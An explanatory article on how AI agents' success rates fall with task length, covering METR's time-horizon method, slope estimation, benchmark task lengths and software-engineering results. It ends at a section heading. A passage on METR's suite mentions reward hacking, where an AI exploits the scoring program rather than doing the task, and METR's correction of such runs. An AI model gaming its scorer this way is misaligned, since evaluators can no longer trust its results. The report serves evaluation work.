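# How AI success rates fall with task length in different domains

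## What a success curve shows

AI agents are language models that use tools to run code, open files, search the web and click through websites, taking many actions in a row without a person stepping in. They usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but how much more often depends on the kind of work. Researchers plot this pattern as a *success curve*, which shows the probability that a particular AI completes a task against *task length*, the time a suitably skilled person needs to complete it.

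The best-known curves come from METR, a research non-profit that introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tasks vary widely in length. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips.

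Whose time counts is a choice. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that timing random people off the street would not be very useful, because those people don't do this work in the real world. METR instead times people with relevant expertise and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not swamp the rest. (For attempts of 30 and 120 minutes the geometric mean is 60 minutes; the ordinary average is 75.)

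METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, adds three cautions about task length. The people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because the parts of a longer task must be connected. Task length also does not depend on the AI's own working time, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than the person.

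People usually quote a success curve's *50% horizon*, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. The *80% horizon* is the length at which it crosses 80%. The 50% horizon leaves out how quickly success falls with task length. For example, two imaginary AIs, Steep and Flat, could both have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, even though Steep's success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer and Flat's barely drops.

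| Task length | Steep (slope 0.6) | Flat (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 63% |
| 25 minutes | 77% | 54% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 400 minutes | 23% | 46% |
| 1,600 minutes | 8% | 42% |

Steep is much better for 25-minute jobs, but Flat is better for 400-minute jobs, at least if failures are easy to spot. The 50% horizon doesn't show this difference. Both slopes are close to real estimates. METR found an average of roughly 0.6 on its own software and research tasks, and a group at MIT found about 0.08 for text-based tasks from across the US labour market.

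### The formula

The slopes in the table refer to *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% success means odds of 4 to 1 and 50% means even odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: about 1.39 at 80%, zero at 50%, and −1.39 at 20%. The detour is worth making because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and a straight line through them sooner or later runs out of the possible range. Log-odds have no such limits. Kwa and colleagues therefore assume that log-odds fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Translated back into probabilities, that straight line becomes an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

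log-odds of success = slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)

The horizon here is the 50% horizon. The *slope* is how far the log-odds fall each time task length doubles.

Steep's 100-minute horizon is two doublings longer than a 25-minute task, so the log-odds of success on that task are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. For Flat, the log-odds at the same two task lengths are 0.16 and −0.16, which give chances of 54% and 46%. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.82 for Steep and 1.08 for Flat.

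Solving the formula for task length gives the 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39. Steep's log-odds rise by 0.6 with each halving of task length, so reaching 1.39 takes about 2.3 halvings, from 100 minutes down to about 20. Flat's rise by only 0.08 per halving, so it takes more than 17 halvings, which puts its 80% horizon at about four hundredths of a second. No task is that short, so the sensible reading is that Flat never reaches 80% on any task. Flat's curve is just as odd for long tasks. Its success rate would fall to 20% only on tasks that take a person 31 years of work without a break, while Steep's falls to 20% at a little over eight hours.

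The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope. It equals 2 raised to the power (1.39 ÷ slope), which is about 2.6 at a slope of 1, about 5 at 0.6 and about 25 at 0.3. Readers can use this formula to check a published curve. Kwa and colleagues reported 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% ones, which implies slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

At higher levels of reliability, the horizon is very short even on a steep curve. Steep's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

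### Slopes in different units

The main studies measure slope in different units. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which gives the 0.6 figure, measures the fall per doubling of task length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of labour-market tasks, reports a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the MIT slope is 0.08 per doubling. That makes the MIT curve about a seventh as steep as METR's, though comparing the published numbers directly would make it seem a little under half as steep.

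METR (2026), a research note on how modelling choices affect the horizons, uses a third convention. It takes the natural logarithm of task length, so its slope is the fall per 2.72-fold increase in length. Dividing a per-doubling slope by 0.693 converts it to this convention without changing the curve, so a slope of 0.6 becomes 0.87.

| Estimate | Per doubling | Per 2.72-fold increase | Per tenfold increase |
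|---|---|---|---|
| METR's average on its own tasks | 0.6 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Mertens and colleagues' refit of METR's data | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Mertens and colleagues' labour-market tasks | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The middle row shows that units don't explain the whole difference. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, just over half of METR's own figure. Pooling may be part of the reason, because a single curve fitted to many AIs with different horizons is flatter than each AI's own curve. Even with the lower slope, the curve for METR's tasks is four times as steep as the one for the labour-market tasks.

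### Position and steepness

A logistic curve has a position and a steepness, and neither can be inferred from the other. The 50% horizon fixes the position. It is the task length beyond which the AI is more likely to fail than succeed, and a longer horizon shifts the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. The slope fixes the steepness, which is how much task length affects the AI's chance of success.

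Success curves for different kinds of work can differ in position or slope. In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, the horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems, which is a difference in position. METR also found a steeper slope on competitive programming problems than on its own tasks, and a much shallower one on questions about videos, where task length was the running time of the video. Because a horizon means little when the slope is too shallow, METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if most AIs had slopes below 0.25 on it. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

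The slope also affects how a change in the horizon relates to a change in success rates. Suppose a new version of each imaginary AI doubles its 50% horizon, from 100 minutes to 200. On 100-minute tasks, Steep's success rate rises from 50% to 65%, while Flat's rises from 50% to 52%, which a user might never notice. If instead both improve from 50% to 55% on 100-minute tasks, Steep's horizon grows to 126 minutes and Flat's to about 570. So on a flat curve, the horizon can grow a lot while the AI gets only slightly better. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own results, so they prefer to report progress as the change in success rates at a given task length.

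### Where the method comes from

Kwa and colleagues published the method in March 2025. They credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing, two years earlier, that AI capability could be described by how long a task takes people. The statistics come from *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate both the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In its common form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty, all multiplied by a number for how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

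METR's version measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, rather than estimating difficulty from the AIs' results. An AI's ability is then also the logarithm of a task length, and that length is its 50% horizon. This lets METR state an AI's ability in minutes, whereas an ordinary exam analysis would produce a score with no outside meaning. METR can also compute one AI's horizon without looking at how the others did. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call anchoring ability to an external scale the key idea of the method, and cite the Lexile scale for reading as an earlier example.

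In the exam model, each question has its own slope, but Kwa and colleagues at METR gave each AI its own slope instead. That choice now looks doubtful. In 2026, METR tested alternatives by predicting results on groups of tasks it had held back, and a single slope for all AIs gave the best predictions. The result covers only METR's tasks, but it suggests that steepness depends more on the tasks than on which AI attempts them. Otherwise, comparing slopes between kinds of work would make little sense.

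Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for the AI. This *difficulty spread* affects what a 50% success rate means. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve therefore shows an average over tasks of a given length, and the AI may fail at a particular task every time or complete it reliably.

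Fitting a single slope also assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and allowed a curve instead, using the same curve for all the AIs. They found that difficulty was almost level between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, a difference that a single slope averages out. On those tasks, an AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

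The method is also running short of tasks. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

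## How the curves are estimated, and where the slope is only assumed

METR can fit success curves to its own tasks because it has human times for them and runs each AI on each task several times. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, come with much less data. For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR combined nine existing benchmarks with its own tasks and some data on Tesla's self-driving software, and relied on scores others had already published. It could measure the slope from scores broken down by task or difficulty group, but had to assume it where the only score was a single percentage for the whole benchmark.

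### Measuring the slope

A success curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope. When METR has results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it estimates both by *maximum likelihood*. This means trying a pair of values, calculating the probability of each observed success and failure under that curve, multiplying the probabilities, and adjusting the pair until the product is as large as possible.

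Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 10-minute and 40-minute tasks, and an AI solves 80% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. The horizon is 40 minutes. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero over two doublings, so the slope is 0.69 per doubling. The curve can pass through these two points exactly, but it can't fit hundreds of tasks exactly, so maximum likelihood is used to find the curve that makes the observed results most probable.

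METR typically gives each AI eight attempts at each task in its own suite. It gives less weight to tasks in a family of similar tasks, so that 16 variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated problems. It estimates error margins by refitting the curve many times on random resamples of the data. The margins are wide. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

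Running an AI eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent attempts would all have the same outcome for about 60% of AI–task pairs, but the actual figure is 83%.

Maximum likelihood is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, and a few odd ones can make a curve look much flatter. When a curve gives an AI a 99.9% chance of success and the AI fails, the product of probabilities shrinks a thousandfold, and flattening the whole curve is often the best way to avoid that. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.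 Those figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.4 to more than 0.6.

Until March 2026, METR's software also made every fitted curve slightly too shallow because it penalized steep slopes. Correcting this mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Assuming the slope

A single overall score can't determine two unknowns. Both AIs in the first two rows below score 65% on the imaginary benchmark, but their curves are very different.

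| | 10-minute tasks | 40-minute tasks | Overall | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.69 | 40 minutes |
| Second AI | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.22 | 143 minutes |
| Curve with an assumed slope | 78% | 52% | 65% | 0.6 | 44 minutes |

When METR has only the overall score, it sets the slope to 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite. It then finds the horizon at which the curve's predicted success rate, averaged over all the task lengths in the benchmark, equals the reported score. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always means a higher predicted score. In the example, this method gives both AIs a horizon of 44 minutes, which is close to the right answer for the first AI but less than a third of it for the second.

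METR warns that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. The shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's on METR's own tasks, but the 0.6 came from those same tasks.

### Lucky guesses and failed humans

An AI that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right, however long they take people. Without a correction, those lucky answers would make the curve look flatter than it is. METR therefore adds a guessing rate for each question: one divided by the number of options for multiple choice, zero for free answers, and 1 in 1,000 for the AIME, an American mathematics exam whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The usual formula in item response theory is:

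chance of success = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × chance from the logistic curve

With this formula, an AI facing a four-option question exactly at its 50% horizon answers correctly 62.5% of the time.

When many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. For three benchmarks, METR therefore replaces the time of a successful attempt with the expected total time for people to try one after another until someone succeeds. On OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, people succeeded 72.36% of the time, so METR divides every OSWorld task length by 0.7236. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer computer-use benchmark, gives OSWorld's median human time as 112 seconds, which the adjustment would raise to 155.

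Dividing every task length by the same number shifts the horizon but not the slope, because the tasks stay the same number of doublings apart. On the AIME, the adjustment also changes the slope, because it divides each question's length by a different number, the success rate of a strong student. METR assumes that this rate falls from 98% on the first of the 15 questions to 10% on the last, and that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Under those assumptions, the three-hour exam allows about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. The adjustment leaves the first almost unchanged but raises the last to about four hours. The range of lengths grows from fivefold to almost fiftyfold, so the same AI results produce a slope less than half as steep.

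METR doesn't adjust its own tasks in this way, because many of the people who failed them lacked the right expertise or didn't try hard enough, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard the tasks are for an AI. METR concedes that this may make its software horizons too short compared with the others. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the data to account for failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), and the horizons grew by 28–47%. This increase is small compared with the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use.

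### Where the task lengths come from

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of task lengths | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | Software and research | Timed people; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks | Measured |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code | Presumably measured |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | One author's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty | Measured |
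| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations | Measured |
| Mock AIME | Exam mathematics | One author's division of exam time among the questions | Measured |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One author's own times on 28 questions | Assumed |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations | Assumed |
| WebArena | Using websites | Human times from recorded sessions | Assumed |
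| RLBench | Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | Length of demonstrations for 18 tasks | Assumed |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Running time of the video | Measured, then excluded |
| Tesla self-driving | Driving on public roads | Distance, converted at assumed speeds | Follows from a constant failure rate |

The entry for SWE-bench Verified is inferred from its absence from METR's list of benchmarks for which it still wanted task-level results (OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench). Getting those results is the first future experiment METR suggests. Without them, the 2025 study could not measure how steep the curves for these four benchmarks are. Any statement that computer use has the same curve as software, only shifted towards shorter tasks, repeats the study's assumption.

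The assumption also weakens METR's rule of excluding benchmarks on which most AIs have slopes below 0.25. Video-MME failed that test, and METR left out individual AIs with slopes that low on GPQA Diamond. But a benchmark with an assumed slope of 0.6 passes automatically, so OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench stayed in the comparison although METR had no evidence that AIs did worse on their longer tasks.

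### When the lengths are wrong

The accuracy of a measured slope depends on the accuracy of the task lengths, but some errors in length don't affect it. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR times people who are new to a project. If newcomers always took three times as long, the two horizons would differ by a factor of three, but the slopes would still be comparable.

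Errors that grow with task length distort the slope. On LiveCodeBench, the author's rule of thumb makes hard problems five times as long as easy ones. METR calculates that they would have to be about 40 times as long for the slope to match the one on its own suite, which it thinks is unlikely. LiveCodeBench's slope is therefore probably steeper, but its size depends on the rule of thumb, which comes from one person's memory of practising for job interviews.

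METR's own suite has a related weakness. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current version have no valid human completion time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. According to METR, most of the longer tasks rely on such estimates. If the experts consistently overestimate how long these tasks take, the true curve is steeper than the fitted one.

Random errors in task length matter too, because they flatten the curve. Some tasks labeled as eight hours really take two, and an AI's successes on them make it look better at long tasks than it is. The reverse happens with short tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates by its researchers and experts fall within a factor of four.

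To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the results, METR added more noise, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. The implied slope rises from about 0.41 to 0.54. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain. Still, if noise can reduce the estimated slope by a quarter on a suite of mostly timed tasks, it could reduce it more on benchmarks with rougher task lengths.

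### Self-driving

The Tesla estimate uses a different method. The data come from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. They show how far cars travel using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software between *disengagements*, when the software stops driving and the human takes over. METR converts distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and it counts an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task.

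It then assumes that a failure is equally likely at every moment of a drive. If *m* is the average time between disengagements, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is e^(−t/m). The 50% horizon is the time at which this chance equals one half, which is *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. For example, a version that averaged 100 miles between disengagements, half of them in cities, would drive for an average of 150 minutes between disengagements and have a horizon of 104 minutes.

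The constant failure rate also determines how steep the curve is. Doubling a trip's length squares the chance of success, so a car with a 71% chance on a 52-minute trip has a 50% chance at 104 minutes and a 25% chance at 208. The log-odds of success fall by about 1 per doubling around the horizon and by 0.69 for very short trips, both steeper than the 0.6 on METR's suite. The real curve for driving may well be flatter, because if some routes are much harder than others, long trips on easy routes will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

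METR considers the missing slope less serious for self-driving, since the average time between failures is already an accepted measure of reliability. It found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, the slowest progress of any domain in the comparison. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, which would make the estimated horizon too long. METR considers the choice of company a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the figures needed.

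### Newer data

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose a later method for estimating human task times on new benchmarks without timing anyone on them. They criticise METR's comparison for relying on special assumptions about each benchmark. Their method estimates the difficulty of every task from which AIs solve it, and uses METR's timed tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time. The relationship is strong, with the logarithm of human time and the estimated difficulty sharing 81% of their variance. They apply the method to untimed tasks that include machine learning competitions and office work.

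BRIDGE can't settle how steep a new domain's curve is, because it infers a task's human time from how hard AIs find it, using the relationship between the two in METR's tasks. It would still assign human times to tasks in a domain where difficulty had nothing to do with human time. Liu and colleagues check their predictions against human times on SWE-bench Verified and on cybersecurity challenges, and report good agreement, but such a check needs the human timings that the method is meant to replace.

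Computer use now has better data of its own. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides human-made solutions to the original OSWorld tasks, but those tasks have become too easy for the best agents. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, by July 2026, so any slope estimated from these tasks would have to come mainly from weaker agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is more useful because two annotators timed each of its longer tasks, which allows a direct comparison of human time with agents' results. It concludes that the pattern from software carries over only partly.

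Other recent work measures length in actions. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight AIs on 120 tasks and found that success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% range of 29 to 58. It counted the actions in a reference solution and rescaled the counts within each family of tasks, so the fall can't be converted into a slope per doubling of human time.

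The number of actions also can't simply be used in place of time. In *OS-Omni*, people averaged 46 actions and 207 seconds on the Android tasks, but 89 actions and only 165 seconds on the macOS tasks.

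## Software engineering

Software engineering has the best-measured success curve of any domain, because METR built a task suite to measure such curves, paid people to do the tasks while being timed, and has run more than 30 AIs on them. The curve's slope is about 0.6 and differs little between weak and strong AIs, but other coding benchmarks give quite different slopes.

### METR's tasks

Version 1.0 of the suite combined three sets of tasks. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password or filling in one missing word of code. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research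 problems. A program scores every task.

Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors who averaged about five years of experience, and paid HCAST contractors bonuses for succeeding and for beating each other's times. Of the 558 attempts on these two sets, 286 succeeded. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that accurately timed each answer, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

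People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. By METR's method, the contractors' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. METR thinks this is artificially low because the payment scheme gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task, and METR made their average score the pass mark. METR therefore counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, however hard it is, instead of measuring how long people took to finish it.

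The AIs get the same instructions and tools as the contractors. METR now runs each AI six times on each task, down from eight. Its staff look for *reward hacking*, where an AI exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the scores of the affected runs.

### One slope for weak and strong AIs

In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that on its own tasks, the curve of success rate against task length had a similar slope for AIs at all levels of ability. As AIs improved, the curve moved towards longer tasks and kept roughly the same shape. It could instead have become flatter, for example if stronger AIs had become good at keeping long projects on track.

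Recent fits look less consistent. Claude Opus 4.6's slope is only about 0.4 when fitted separately, although unusual failures on easy tasks and errors in the task lengths could explain much of the difference. In a test from METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, a single slope shared by all AIs still predicted results best. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted each AI's results on the missing family.

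METR first tried moving each AI's slope part of the way towards the average. The further it moved them, the better the predictions became, and they were best when all the AIs shared one slope. METR also tried ten other approaches, none of which predicted better. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that a surprising failure on an easy task would distort the curve less. Another averaged the results on tasks of similar length instead of using a formula.

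METR interprets this to mean that estimating a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information. It doesn't prove that all AIs have the same slope, and the choice affects individual results. METR's figures imply that a shared slope cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 36 minutes. They also imply that the shared slope is about 0.58, close to the older average.

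In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that under the usual method, an AI that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. A shared slope prevents this, but it also fixes the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds nothing to what the 50% horizon shows about a particular AI.

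### The latest horizons

METR introduced version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Some time horizons changed considerably between versions.

| AI | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
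| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Both columns predate the March 2026 software correction, so the recent horizons are somewhat too long. METR attributes most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

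The long end of the curve warrants caution for two reasons. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, so METR has few tasks hard enough to show where the success rate of an AI with a very long horizon drops. And only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. These are probably the five RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1, and if so, METR has no measured completion time for any HCAST task that long.

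A few tasks can change a model's time horizon by hours. METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but 34 are public to some degree. Without those 34, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Between the two models, the success rate rose from zero to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate.

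The estimated lengths of the long tasks could also be too high or too low. The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high, as in any noisy data. But on the longer tasks, often more than half of the human attempts failed, so the times of the successful ones may be too low. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to test it. If the times on the long tasks are too low, the true curve is shallower than the fitted one.

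METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a different set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of them would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and more of them are open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in version 1.1.

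### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even METR's own success curve isn't a simple logistic curve. METR considered fitting a more flexible shape, but its suite has too few tasks to estimate many extra numbers for each AI. When METR tried separate flexible curves in March 2026, they predicted no better than the shared slope. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, addressed the shortage of tasks by fitting one flexible shape to all 26 AIs.

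They proposed two statistical models. Model 1 replaces the straight line with a curve:

log-odds of success = ability − *b* × *f*(log₂ task length)

In Model 1, each AI has its own ability, but *b* and the function *f* are the same for all of them. The function converts the time a task takes a human into the task's difficulty for an AI. It can be curved but never decreases, so a longer task is never easier on average. If *f* is a straight line, Model 1 is the same as METR's curve with a shared slope.

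Model 2 also estimates the difficulty of every individual task:

task difficulty = *f*(log₂ task length) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows all the tasks in a family to be unusually hard or easy for their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. For example, if most AIs fail one 20-minute task, Model 2 can assign that task a high difficulty without doing the same for every 20-minute task. Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. To predict success at a given length, it averages over the estimated range of difficulties among tasks of that length.

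A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was built from at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on tasks they hadn't used for fitting. They divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Keeping each family within one group prevents a model from being tested on near-copies of the tasks it was fitted to.

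Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions in four ways. The first two scores compare the predicted chance of success with what happened and penalize confident mistakes heavily. The other two test the horizons directly. For the 50% horizon, the penalty is the same for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon as for a success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty for a success on a longer one, since the AI should succeed on at least 80% of the shorter tasks. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave twelve comparisons.

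METR's shared slope beat separate slopes in eleven of the twelve, which supports METR's earlier finding. Models 1 and 2 beat the shared slope in all twelve. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, all three methods give almost the same curve.

This is because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a straight-line fit with a slope of 0.6, an AI with a horizon of nine and a half minutes, in the middle of that range, would succeed on 73% of 3-minute tasks and 27% of 30-minute tasks. Under the flexible fit, the two success rates are much closer together.

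This is why a tenfold increase in the horizon means less in the flat stretch than elsewhere. It also makes horizons there sensitive to small changes in the results. That may be one reason the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed the mix of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2 and plotted them on METR's chart. The points almost matched METR's published horizons, more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's method may therefore be better at ranking AIs by overall ability than at finding the task length at which each succeeds half the time.

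They don't explain why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time on this. If that time varies a lot from task to task, some tasks may take longer than others only because their instructions are longer.

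The flat stretch also makes extrapolation riskier. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond the longest tasks in the suite, where the curve could again be unusually flat or steep.

### Different kinds of task at different lengths

Length isn't the only thing that changes along METR's curve. A SWAA task asks for one answer, most HCAST tasks require an AI to work through files and commands over many steps, and RE-Bench consists of research problems. Kwa and colleagues note a sudden drop in success where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. Their version 1.0 results show how far apart the three sets are:

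| AI | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute–30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | not reported | 65% | 40% |

The same problem can arise within HCAST. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the pseudonymous critic shash42 pointed out that version 1.0 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, although the best AIs' horizons had been in that range for most of the year. Judging by HCAST's published task descriptions, most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training machine learning models. A company that trained its AI heavily on those two skills could lengthen the AI's horizon without making it better at long tasks in general.

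Task length alone can't easily explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on the six tasks of two to four hours, yet Kwa and colleagues report that it completed some tasks of more than four hours. According to shash42, most of the six tasks were security puzzles. shash42 speculated that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking skills for safety reasons.

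A reader commenting on the essay checked whether the link between length and success depended on the very short SWAA tasks. With those tasks included, the average success rate across all AIs falls by about 7 percentage points each time task length doubles, and length explains 83% of the variation between tasks. Excluding them makes the fall slightly larger but reduces the variation explained to 51%. One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of lengths would lower that percentage even if the relationship were real. For example, length could explain none of the variation if every task took 47 minutes.

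Success rates fall with length even among tasks that resemble real work, but a good part of the fall could come from other things that change with length. METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving a task one point for each of 16 features it had, such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. Longer tasks tended to be messier. On HCAST tasks, each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected for the task's length. METR cautions that it chose the features partly because it expected AIs of the time to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect.

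### SWE-bench Verified

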